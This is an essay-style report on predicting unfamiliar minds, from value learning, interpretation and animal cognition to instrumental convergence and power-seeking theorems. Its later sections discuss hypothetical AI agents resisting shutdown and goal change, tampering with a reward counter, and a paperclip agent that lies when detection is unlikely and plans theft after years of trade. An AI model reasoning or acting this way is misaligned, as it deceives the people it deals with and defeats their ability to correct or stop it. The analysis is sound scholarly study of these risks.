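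People don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about which of two choices was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. But people agree often enough for Armstrong to think that learning human values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes that researchers find out what people assume about one another and build those assumptions into AI systems. A reader of his post objected that identifying the assumptions is no easier than identifying people's values. Armstrong agreed, but thought that both could be done.

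Philosophers had already met a similar problem in the theory of interpretation. Donald Davidson considered an interpreter trying to understand a speaker whose language she does not know. Whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on what it means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson argued that she can begin only by assuming that most of his beliefs are true, as far as she can judge. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

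Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that the interpreter should instead assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as her own are. In his example, a guest arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The guest can see a man with a martini glass, but that man is drinking water and isn't a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher who is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wanted the guest to be right would have to say that he meant the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter would conclude that he meant the man he could see and was mistaken about him, as she would have been in his place.

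In 1974, David Lewis extended charity to desires, suggesting that interpreters should perhaps attribute to someone the desires they themselves would have had in that person's place. This works well for the coffee drinker but badly for the paperclip agent, because no interpreter imagining themselves in its place would think of wanting paperclips. Davidson's assumption is much safer, since the paperclip agent needs mostly true beliefs to make paperclips. An interpreter can therefore be charitable about an unfamiliar agent's beliefs and reasoning without being charitable about its goals.

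Davidson would also have rejected some of Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives. He held that a creature must be largely rational to have beliefs and desires at all. On this view it makes no sense to say that a woman hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most, because part of wanting something is tending to pursue it. Davidson seems right about the extreme cases, but his view doesn't settle whether the coffee drinker wants to cut down, since she is largely rational either way.

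### An alien observer

The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether a sufficiently intelligent observer would be unable to learn how an alien mind works. Armstrong answered by imagining an alien who studies human beings. She soon notices that what people say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Members of her own species are sincere roughly when they speak in public and with strong emotion, so she assumes the same is true of humans.

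The observer finds plenty of evidence for her interpretation. People praise powerful men in public and mock them in private, but they also obey them, which matches the praise. She decides that people mock these men to bond with friends. When someone writes calmly that strong emotions are authentic, she thinks he has accidentally revealed the truth.

The humans find it hard to correct her. If they explain the mistake calmly and in private, she ignores what they say, though she may politely agree because she thinks that is the custom. If they then stage an emotional public announcement, it sounds false because they planned it calmly beforehand. She correctly concludes that this kind of public emotion is insincere, but this conclusion only adds to her theory without making it more accurate.

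She could test her theory on matters of fact. When people have a reason to lie about something she can check independently, she can see whether their public or private statements are more often true. This would probably make her less confident in her theory. But she can't check what people want in the same way, so she would have to assume that those who are honest about facts in private are also honest in private about their wishes. The assumption is modest and we would make it too, but she could reject it without contradicting her observations.

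Armstrong isn't sure that the problem is insoluble. The alien might need only a few key assumptions and learn the rest from observation, or it might need many detailed assumptions. His story makes the second possibility plausible, but it can't show how common such failures would be.

### When the explanations make different predictions

If two explanations fit everything an agent would ever do, they also make the same predictions. A guard doesn't need to know whether an intruder loves money or hates it and always does what he hates, because the intruder will go to the safe either way. So Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less worrying than it sounds for someone who only wants to predict behaviour. It is mainly about what an agent wants, and doesn't settle how well an observer can predict the agent's actions.

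An agent's actual goal matters more to anyone who intends to act on its behalf. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong points out that explanations with identical predictions could lead to vastly different results if an AI system tried to satisfy the preferences they describe. If the system modelled the coffee drinker as perfectly rational, it would bring her a sixth cup, but if it modelled her as having a weakness for caffeine, it might hide the coffee. One reader noted that people who try heroin behave as if they want more of it, so a system might infer that everyone wants heroin and that those who have never tried it are making a mistake.

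The explanations can also make different predictions in practice, because no real observer knows an agent's whole policy. Suppose a clinic offers the coffee drinker a free course on cutting down. She may well accept if she has a weakness for caffeine, but she should refuse if she drinks exactly as much as she wants. If she accepts, someone who believes she is perfectly rational can always say that she must have wanted to attend a course, but he couldn't have predicted that she would accept.

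They differ again if her abilities change. Suppose she became perfectly good at getting what she wants, while her wants stayed the same.

| How she chooses now | What she wants | What she would then do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly well, with a weakness for caffeine | To sleep well | Drink less coffee |
| Perfectly | Exactly what she does now | Carry on as before |
| Always picks what she hates most | Anything but what she does now | Stop doing what she does now |
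| By fixed habit | Nothing | Nobody could say |
| Reverses each wish before acting on it | To sleep badly | Drink more coffee |

An observer who has predicted an agent correctly for years may therefore predict it wrongly once it becomes more capable. She can't foresee this from the agent's old behaviour, because all five explanations fit that behaviour equally well.

### Looking inside the agent

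Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the observer knows only what the agent does, but she may learn more by examining how it decides. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* illustrates this with a short program that plays Alice's poker hand. The program estimates the probability that Alice will win and calls if it is above one half. Changing "above" to "below" gives a program that seems to be trying to lose. If the second program also judges Bob's hand differently, both can make the same choice in this hand. An observer could then tell the programs apart by reading their code, but not from the choice alone.

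The reader still has to know what the numbers in the code represent. The program bases its estimate partly on the strength of Alice's cards and partly on how confidently Bob is playing. If Alice thinks Bob often bluffs, his confidence may suggest a weak hand, and a program that appears to be trying to win may be trying to lose. One way to check is to see whether the program learns to correct its estimates in the right direction whenever Bob shows his cards. If it does, it is reasonable to conclude that it is estimating his hand.

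So an observer who looks inside the agent replaces a very general assumption about how it chooses with narrower assumptions about what its parts do, many of which are testable. Armstrong still regards an agent's preferences as an interpretation, even if the observer has a complete simulation of its brain. Another reader of his posts raised a difficulty specific to agents who model one another. When a man predicts how his wife will react to something, his brain represents her wishes as well as his own, and an observer who found both would have to work out which were his.

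## Whether empathy works on non-human minds

People often try to understand another mind by imagining themselves in its place. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference. He thinks it works well enough on other humans, who have the same kind of brain, but fails on aliens, AI systems and other minds built differently.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out his argument in a 2008 blog post, *Humans in Funny Suits*. Science-fiction fans use the phrase for aliens who think like human beings, whatever they look like. The argument has four steps:

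1. A human brain is too complex for anyone to predict from an explicit model of how it works.
2. People predict one another anyway, by making their own brains imitate the other person's.
3. This works because human brains are built alike.
4. It therefore fails for a mind that has emotions the predictor has never felt, or has no emotions.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about complexity by pointing out that nobody can build a brain or write a program that predicts people as well as people do. But a predictor may not need to understand how a brain works, just as someone taking Dennett's intentional stance toward a chess computer doesn't need to know its code.

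The claim about imitation is a version of simulation theory. On Yudkowsky's account, a woman facing an angry man need not be angry herself, because her brain holds only a "shadow" of his anger. The projection experiments suggest that people rely heavily, but not exclusively, on their own reactions. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky limits the claim to human predictors. An AI system could run a separate model of a person, using different algorithms, without putting itself into that person's state.

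Yudkowsky thinks human brains are alike because humans reproduce sexually. A complex organ such as the eye depends on many genes working together, and a child inherits a mixture of both parents' genes. If the parents' eyes followed different designs, the child's might not work. By the same reasoning, one person may be angrier than another, but nearly everyone has the same machinery for anger. He adds that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Psychologists dispute how uniform the expressions are, but his argument about genes doesn't depend on their being uniform.

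To show why imitation fails on other kinds of mind, Yudkowsky imagines an alien from a universe with four spatial dimensions. People can't learn to see as the alien does from a description of it, because they can't rearrange their visual cortex. He thinks emotions are similar. An alien with no sense of humour would not understand why anyone watches the Marx Brothers. He tells his readers not to pity it, because they have never "antled", a word he made up for something humans don't do.

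This last step goes too far. As a reader of the post pointed out, it is easier to imagine a person without a familiar feature than a person with an extra one. People can predict a man with psychopathy fairly well by leaving out guilt, and might predict the humourless alien by leaving out jokes. A predictor can also imitate an alien's reasoning without sharing its feelings, as with the paperclip agent. The argument is strongest against using empathy to discover an emotion or goal that humans lack.

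People may also project their own tastes without trying to imagine the other mind at all. Yudkowsky's example is the artists who drew alien invaders carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably had not thought about what aliens would find attractive. They found the women attractive and treated that as a fact about the women that any creature would notice.

### Natural selection

Yudkowsky's favourite example of something that doesn't work like a human mind is natural selection, which produces complex organisms without feeling or planning anything. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he describes how some biologists before 1966, including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, misjudged it by believing that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey.

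Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, summarises Wynne-Edwards's argument that a group that exhausts its food dies out, while a group whose members hold back survives. If the tendency to hold back is genetic, it should spread as restrained groups replace greedy ones. George Williams and other critics replied that cheats would ruin the arrangement. When some foxes have fewer cubs and leave rabbits uneaten, the cubs of less restrained foxes eat those rabbits. Restraint then becomes rarer within the group, even though the group would do better if every fox held back.

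Restraint can still spread if enough of the benefit goes to other animals that carry the same genes. Yudkowsky gives the condition as

C/B < F_ST,

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbours. Suppose that holding back costs a fox the equivalent of one cub and gains its neighbours the equivalent of four. C/B is then 1/4, so the neighbours must on average be more closely related than half-siblings. Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruistic groups were twice as fit as selfish ones. Altruists survived alongside selfish individuals when altruism cost them 3 per cent of their fitness and each group had 25 members. Doubling either the cost or the size of the group eliminated them.

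A bird may lay four large eggs instead of eight small ones because more of its chicks will survive that way, so a small family isn't evidence of restraint for the good of the group.

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests why the biologists found restraint so plausible. If a woman's tribe were running short of food, she might propose that each couple have only one child. She wouldn't think of proposing that everyone have as many children as possible and eat other people's, because her brain doesn't consider plans she would hate. Natural selection has no such filter. If Yudkowsky is right, the biologists overlooked cannibalism much as the guard in the earlier example overlooked paperclips.

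A laboratory experiment on flour beetles later produced cannibalism. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) chose every 37 days which whole populations would found the next ones, favouring those with many adults in one set and those with few in another. He also kept a control series to measure the effect of selection among individuals within each population.

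*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Cannibalism was more common in the populations selected for small size. Yudkowsky says the adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

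Selecting for small populations therefore did not produce beetles that restrained their breeding. But Yudkowsky leaves out the other half of the experiment, in which Wade selected for large populations. Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism became less common in that half, so the beetles did evolve a kind of restraint, though in what they ate and not in how they bred. Wade also selected directly for low numbers, which eating the young is an effective way to achieve, rather than testing whether wild predators conserve their prey. Someone who had listed the ways a beetle population could shrink might have predicted the result.

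The experiment also doesn't show that group selection is ineffective. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, which concluded that group selection had worked in every laboratory experiment. The dispute is mainly about group selection in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that it works best when groups are small, closely related and rarely exchange members, and when whole groups die out. Most biologists think this combination is rare, but the question is still open.

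Selection among individuals can be just as hard to predict by intuition. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that when researchers selected plants for large leaf area, their descendants had smaller leaves. Leaf area depended partly on how the plants affected one another, so the plants with the largest leaves may have been those that did best by harming their neighbours.

Yudkowsky's explanation of the biologists' mistake is a guess about other people's motives. He gives no direct evidence that Wynne-Edwards began with a picture of harmonious nature and then looked for arguments to support it. Wynne-Edwards may just have made an ordinary scientific error by overestimating the strength of group selection. Natural selection is also an extreme test of empathy because it has no beliefs or desires to imagine, so animals are a fairer test.

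### Chimpanzees

*Emotion In Man And Animal* (Hebb, 1946) describes a two-year attempt at the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology to record the behavior of adult chimpanzees without using human terms for their moods. The result was an almost endless list of separate acts in which the researchers could find no order. But when they called one animal friendly and another hateful, a newcomer to the staff could use these descriptions to handle the animals more safely.

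Hebb reported what happened at the laboratory and did not run a controlled comparison of two groups of keepers. But the colony had 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees, and the staff had watched all but two of them daily for between 6 and 19 years.

Two of the animals, Bimba and Pati, attacked people. The staff said that Bimba was friendly but quick-tempered, and that Pati hated human beings. They also thought they could tell the attacks apart, because Bimba seemed to respond openly to a threat or to teasing, while Pati was stealthy. But a record of the attacks showed that Bimba made more unprovoked ones than Pati and sometimes lured people within reach by seeming friendly. The two actually differed in how they behaved the rest of the time, since Bimba usually sought people's company and Pati rarely did.

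The staff's terms were useful even though they were wrong about what distinguished the attacks. A newcomer who hears that Bimba is quick-tempered can infer from people he has known that she will usually be friendly but may suddenly lash out. He would have to watch her for months to learn the same thing by listing her movements.

Human terms didn't fit every animal. An exceptionally friendly chimpanzee called Frank spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's arm before biting it, and nobody could agree why. The staff gave up trying to explain the moods of another chimpanzee, Kambi. Hebb says the staff declined to name an emotion more often than they named one, which makes the names they did use more credible.

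The staff also had to learn some signs that a person would misread if she relied only on imagining herself as the chimpanzee. A chimpanzee may scream merely because food is coming, and a sputtering noise with the lips is usually friendly.

The staff may not have been using empathy in Yudkowsky's sense. Hebb thought they recognised an emotion mainly by noticing how an animal's behaviour departed from what was normal for that animal. He argued that people recognise one another's emotions in the same way. A jealous man may sincerely think his disapproval is purely moral, while his friends can see that he is jealous. If Hebb is right, people can learn a good deal about another mind from long acquaintance, without imitating it. They would still depend on some similarity, because the patterns the staff recognised in the chimpanzees were ones they already knew from human beings.

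The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin* discusses what the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial", the refusal to see similarities between humans and other animals. Hebb took a more limited position. He thought it reasonable to discuss jealousy in primates but nonsense to discuss it in earthworms.

### Dogs' guilty looks

Many dog owners say their dog looks guilty when it has done something wrong. It lowers its head, looks away and drops its tail. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested whether this look depends on what the dog has done. Fourteen owners each told their dog not to eat a treat and left the room. The dog sometimes ate the treat, and Horowitz sometimes misled the owner about whether it had. Owners scolded the dog if they believed it had disobeyed.

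The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and the effect was strongest when the dog had done nothing wrong. The look therefore seems to be a response to the owner's behaviour. Dogs may still feel guilt, but the look is poor evidence that they do. An owner who relies on it may punish an innocent dog and then take its reaction as proof that it misbehaved.

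A dog that shrinks from a scolding may well be afraid or trying to appease its owner, and people can understand both. The owners' mistake was to add guilt, which requires the dog to connect the scolding with something it did earlier and to regard that act as wrong.

Relatedness may explain why human terms worked better for the chimpanzees. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago, compared with roughly ninety million for humans and dogs. Fear and anger are probably old enough for all three species to have inherited them, while guilt may be much more recent. If so, a person's own reactions should be a good guide to an animal's fear and a worse guide to anything like remorse. People have also bred dogs for thousands of years and may have favoured those with appealing faces, so a dog's face may make it seem more like us than it is.

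But the two studies are hard to compare, because Horowitz ran an experiment that could show the owners were wrong, while Hebb mostly reported what his colleagues found useful. When Hebb did check his colleagues' beliefs about Bimba's attacks against a record, those beliefs were wrong too.

### When people see human minds in other things

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an account of when people anthropomorphise, or attribute human characteristics to something that isn't human. People know far more about human beings than about anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first. They are more likely to apply it when the thing looks or moves like a person, and less likely when they have better knowledge of how it works.

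The other two factors are motives. People anthropomorphise more when they need to explain or predict what something will do, as when a driver pleads with a car that won't start. They also do it more when they lack human company and want a companion.

A pet dog scores highly on all three factors because it has an expressive face, its owner has to anticipate what it will do, and many people keep dogs for company. An earthworm scores low on all three. The account explains when people will anthropomorphise, but not when they will be right to. The Yerkes staff badly needed to predict what their chimpanzees would do, which would have encouraged them to use human terms whether or not the terms worked.

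Epley and his colleagues' account partly answers a complaint about *Humans in Funny Suits*. One reader called its warning against assuming that aliens are like us "very weak advice", because following it can only make people less certain about everything. The reader thought a warning about one's judgement when drunk was more useful, because people also learn from it when to be confident. If the account is right, a lonely person talking to a machine with a friendly face has particular reason to doubt her own impressions.

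She would still need to know which of her predictions to doubt, and *Anthropomorphic Optimism* suggests one test. If she predicts that an unfamiliar mind will do exactly what she wants, she should check whether she has a reason that doesn't depend on her own preferences. This test would have cast doubt on the prediction about predators, but it wouldn't help a dog owner who sees guilt that he would rather not see.

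### Evolved aliens

If Yudkowsky's aliens evolved, they might be less strange than he suggests. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to share our concern with things like food and offspring. He thinks social aliens may also be loyal to their group, resent members who don't do their share, and even care about their reputation.

Knowing what an alien needs supports some predictions about what it would protect, but not about how it would feel. An alien short of food would probably defend its stores, whether or not it had anything like human hunger. Its feelings might matter more for predicting what it would do after a fight over the stores. Human beings often hold a grudge and sometimes forgive, but an alien might do neither.

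Even the basic needs could take unfamiliar forms. Many ants, bees and wasps are sterile workers that help their queen reproduce. A reader of *Sympathetic Minds* suggested that intelligent aliens organised this way would have little reason to want independence. An individual worker might not mind dying for the colony, so threatening to kill her might achieve very little.

Yudkowsky allows that some aliens may have evolved sympathy, which this report calls affective empathy, the same way humans did. In his view, human sympathy began with care for relatives and spread to allies, because someone who winces when her friends are hurt will help them in many different ways. He thinks that aliens without sympathy might still trade with us and keep treaties for fear of reprisal, but would never be our friends.

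The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in 1985 that intelligent aliens would think like us in important respects, because every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. Aliens would have to divide hard problems into easier ones, for instance, and would probably discover arithmetic. This argument gives people some reason to trust their simulations of an alien's reasoning, but no reason to assume that the alien wants what they want.

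Minsky's argument applies to any agent with limited resources, including an artificial one, while Bostrom's applies only to evolved creatures. However, a language model may pick up human patterns from its training text.

### A saucer of mud

A predictor may learn what an unfamiliar agent wants without understanding why. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he replies that it isn't for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thinks this makes no sense until he can say what is desirable about the mud, such as that he enjoys it, that it is a symbol, or that he likes having something of his own.

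A neighbour could still predict what a man who wants a saucer of mud will do. The man will probably take a saucer to the river bank, refuse a clean one in exchange, and be annoyed if somebody washes it. Anscombe held that the most basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and the man would show that sign. So a motive can be predictable but unintelligible, at least in the sense that nobody else can see its appeal. Anscombe might reply that we shouldn't call this wanting if the man really can't say anything in the mud's favour, but his neighbour could still predict where he will take the saucer.

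An observer trying to predict what a man who wants mud will do would have more trouble with cases she hasn't seen, just as she would have trouble predicting whether a paperclip agent would value a bent paperclip. If the man told her that he likes the feel of cool mud on his hands, she could guess that he would accept wet clay and lose interest once the mud dried out. If he wants mud for no further reason, she would have to offer him clay and see whether he takes it.

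## What can be predicted without shared values

A man's neighbour can't predict where he will take his saucer without knowing that he wants mud. But some steps serve so many goals that an observer may be able to predict them without knowing the goal. Someone saving money, for example, could be planning almost anything.

### Three ways to predict an unfamiliar agent

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

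An observer can start from the agent's design and expect it to pursue a particular goal if its designers have managed to give it that goal. Whether this prediction is right depends on the designers' skill as well as their intentions. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) imagines a chess robot with an internal counter of the games it has won. If its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess. An observer who knew only that they wanted a chess player would make the wrong prediction.

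If an agent is a copy of a human being, an observer can predict it from the motives it inherited. Bostrom describes a detailed digital copy of a particular person's brain, which might keep that person's motives even after becoming far more intelligent. The observer could then simulate the copy much as she would simulate the person. Bostrom advises caution, because the copying or later improvements could easily corrupt the motives.

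Finally, she can ask what the agent would need regardless of its final goals. Bostrom says the agent has convergent instrumental reasons to pursue such things, because they would help it achieve many different final goals. This method works better on more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice what would help them. It is also the only one of the three methods she can use on an agent of unknown origin.

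### Goals that serve most other goals

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't play chess when it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better, and to resist anyone who wants to change its goal to playing draughts. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) adds that it should make copies of itself if the copies would play more chess.

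In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Many people fill in a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would call that a drive. The distinction matters for prediction because an urge can persist when it is no longer useful, as hunger does in someone on a diet, while an instrumental goal should disappear once it stops serving the final goal.

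Bostrom's convergent goals are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources, but he also gives exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy, so it may care more about preserving its goal than about surviving. An agent might even change its goals to win other agents' trust, for example by coming to value keeping its promises and letting them verify the change. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. And an agent may not bother to acquire resources if it can't use them or if its rivals already hold them.

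An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal still needs to know something about its situation, and has to assume that it pursues its goals coherently. Omohundro thinks an advanced agent would. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. An agent that could modify itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is less sure, because removing every inconsistency takes effort, and an agent that doesn't expect to be exploited may lose little by keeping a few.

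### Counting possible goals

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly argue from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make the argument precise. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they prove that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most goals.

A small example shows the idea. An agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, such as being switched off for good. The right door leads to a choice among three other end states. Suppose that the agent's values for the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the one it values most, and only one of them is behind the left door, so

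P(right door is best) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

If there were 99 end states behind the right door, the probability that the agent would choose it would be 99 per cent. An observer could predict the agent's choice with some confidence without knowing anything about what it wanted.

The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about where it ends up, not about how long it takes or what it does on the way. It also assumes that the agent knows what is behind each door, cannot come back, and always makes the best choice for its goal.

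Turner and colleagues' theorems start from any goal and cover every way of reassigning its values among the end states, so they do not require random draws. If an agent wants one of the four states and is indifferent among the rest, reassigning the values gives four possible goals, and three of them favour the right door. However the agent ranks the states, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the right door as the left.

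Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen forever, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. Staying alive is therefore best for most possible goals in the game, although few of those goals resemble the usual score. They conclude that agents that choose optimally and care about the long run would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

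They also show that the more powerful position isn't always the better one. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a junction from which it can reach any of three end states, or take a direct route that leads to only two of them. The junction gives it more power, but the direct route gets it to either of those two states sooner, so the junction is better for only a third of goals. Options that the agent can't find are also of little use to it. Some lottery ticket would make a person rich, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win when she can't tell which ticket it is.

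### What the critics dispute

The count weights every swapped goal equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify good ones, but add that goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

Training could change the result a great deal. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that training has made the agent value being switched off above the other three end states, and that otherwise the count applies. The probability that the right door is best is then 0.2 × 3/4, or 15 per cent. Training could also raise the probability, for instance if every task had rewarded the agent for accumulating money. The count is a reasonable starting point for an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal, but observers will usually know something about a machine built for a purpose.

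In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asks how much follows. He points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take. An agent that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop on the way to develop new technology.

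Like Turner and colleagues, Gallow finds that random desires favour choices that lead to more choices. This bias depends on the agent being able to choose later. If the right door led to one of its three end states at random, the agent would compare the left-hand state with an average of the other three. On Gallow's assumptions, each door would then be best half the time.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that will make it take the first prize. The possible outcomes are the first prize with its old desires, the second prize with its old desires, and the first prize with new desires. If the agent's values for these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, changing its desires is best only one time in three.

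There is a weaker bias towards actions with predictable results. An action that could lead to many different outcomes has a value close to their average, so it is less likely to be the best of several options.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. In one of his examples, an agent can end a game and be sure to live, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because only playing leads to further choices, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play at least one round than to stop immediately.

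This seems a strange thing to predict about a real agent. The prediction arises because Gallow's random desires can concern anything, including how the agent pursues its ends. He thinks we should allow for this, because an agent that loves calculating pi might not want to take time away from its sums to collect resources. The agents that Turner and colleagues describe care only about which states they are in. The goals that people usually discuss, such as making paperclips or winning at chess, also concern little besides a few results. An agent with a goal like that would rarely object to gathering money or wire, so the bias towards resources may be stronger for such goals than for Gallow's random ones. But that depends on which goals machines will have, and Gallow is right that finding this out requires empirical work.

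Other critics question particular steps in the argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two leading kinds of account supports his alarming conclusions. If money promotes a goal by making success more likely, the account needs a baseline for comparison. An agent that spends time acquiring money may be more likely to succeed than one without money, but less likely than if it had spent that time pursuing its goal directly.

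Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means only to goals it has, so an agent that has abandoned a goal is no longer required to take the means to it. In reply to a forum post of the same title about the paper, one reader wrote that people will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values. This reply seems to be enough for prediction. Even if rationality doesn't require it to keep its goals, an agent that chooses each action by how many paperclips it expects to result will not choose to stop wanting paperclips, unless the change would lead to more of them.

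In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the claim that AI agents will disempower humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he had already criticised the mathematical results. But a predictor may need only a much weaker claim, just as a shopkeeper can have reason to lock the till without thinking that every customer would steal.

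### Dealing with the paperclip agent

Suppose a woman owns a steel wire mill, and the paperclip agent wants to buy from her. The agent is capable and well informed, and she has no reason to think it is honest. She might try to predict its behaviour as she would a hostile human's.

Asking what an agent would gain can help predict its behaviour even when its values differ from ours. If a wire seller knows that an agent wants paperclips, she can guess that it would like to take delivery of her wire without paying. Even if she doesn't know its goal, she can guess that it would welcome money or electricity. But she may miss a gain that is specific to its goal. For example, if it casually asks about her garden fence, she probably won't suspect that it is interested in the steel.

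It may even be easier to predict when the agent will lie than when a person will. As Levine's experiments showed, many people stay honest even when a lie would suit them better. An agent that places no value on honesty has no such scruple. Suppose a lie would gain it 1,000 paperclips if she believed it and cost it 5,000 in lost trade if she found out, while the truth would make no difference. If p is the chance that she finds out, the agent will lie when

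1,000 × (1 − p) > 5,000 × p,

which means when p is below 1/6. She could therefore make it honest by checking what it tells her more often, provided that it knew she was doing so.

Checking an agent's claims works on any kind of liar because it doesn't require understanding the liar's motives. If the agent says it has made a payment, a user can call the bank. But a very capable agent may control more of the evidence than a human liar could, including the voice that answers the user's call.

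The effects of threats are harder to predict. As Gallow points out, nobody can judge what an agent would want to avoid without knowing what it does want. Most goals give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since they require it to keep running. But threatening to switch it off will achieve little if another copy is running elsewhere. The threat will also fail if the agent wants only to make paperclips and obeying would mean making no more of them, because it would then have nothing to lose by refusing.

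To make a better threat, she would need to know its goal in some detail. Threatening to melt down its stock of paperclips would work if it wants as many as possible to exist, but not if it only wants to have made them. She should also consider how it might respond. Bostrom argues that such an agent often has an instrumental reason to eliminate threats to itself and its goals, and by threatening it she has shown that she is one. Omohundro adds that an agent might deliberately come to value retribution, even when retaliating harms it, and make this known to deter people. If so, it might retaliate when she expected it to accept the loss.

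Bargaining is more likely to work, because she has wire and the agent wants some. To get a good price, she would need to know how patient the agent is, since it might be willing to wait a century for a slightly larger delivery.

She also has to ask why the agent would keep its side of the deal. People keep promises partly because they would be ashamed to break them, but the agent will keep its promises only as long as doing so leads to more paperclips. Suppose trade brings it 10 tonnes of wire a month, and it could steal the 50 tonnes in her warehouse at any time. Its best plan may be to trade honestly for years and steal the wire just before she retires. She would be safer keeping less wire there. She might also trust the agent more if it had made promise-keeping one of its final goals, as Bostrom suggests, and she could verify this.

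Appeals to guilt, loyalty or shame should fail because the agent has none of these, but they may seem to work. If a supplier tells the agent that she feels betrayed by a late payment, it may apologise and pay at once because it has learned that she might stop supplying it. It may care about its reputation for the same reason. She could easily mistake the apology for remorse.

She could learn little from its manner. People are poor at judging even other humans' honesty this way, and she does not know whether the agent pauses before a lie or before any difficult sum. With enough time, she could record its pauses and check whether they preceded false statements. The staff at Yerkes learned the meaning of a chimpanzee's scream in a similar way. But unlike a chimpanzee, which does not usually scream to mislead its keepers, the agent may start pausing before true statements if it discovers what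 she is doing.

### When some values are shared

Omohundro says that his chess robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". This fairly describes how little the robot would care about people, but a human sociopath would be much easier to deal with. He would sometimes be hungry or bored, he would prefer to stay out of prison, and someone could buy his cooperation with things unrelated to chess.

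So the mill owner's methods would work better on a buyer who shared some of her values. The table compares a man with psychopathy, an agent with ordinary human wants plus a passion for counting sand, and the paperclip agent.

| What she tries | Man with psychopathy | Human wants and a passion for sand | Paperclip agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what the buyer would gain | Works | Works unless sand is involved | Works for gains she can connect with paperclips |
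| Threatening prison or shutdown | Works if the penalty is large enough | Usually works | Works only if it would mean fewer paperclips |
| Offering a share of the profits | Works | Works | Works if money buys more wire |
| Appealing to guilt | Mostly fails | Usually works | Fails |
| Watching for signs of nerves | Helps very little | Helps very little | Doesn't help without a record of past signs |

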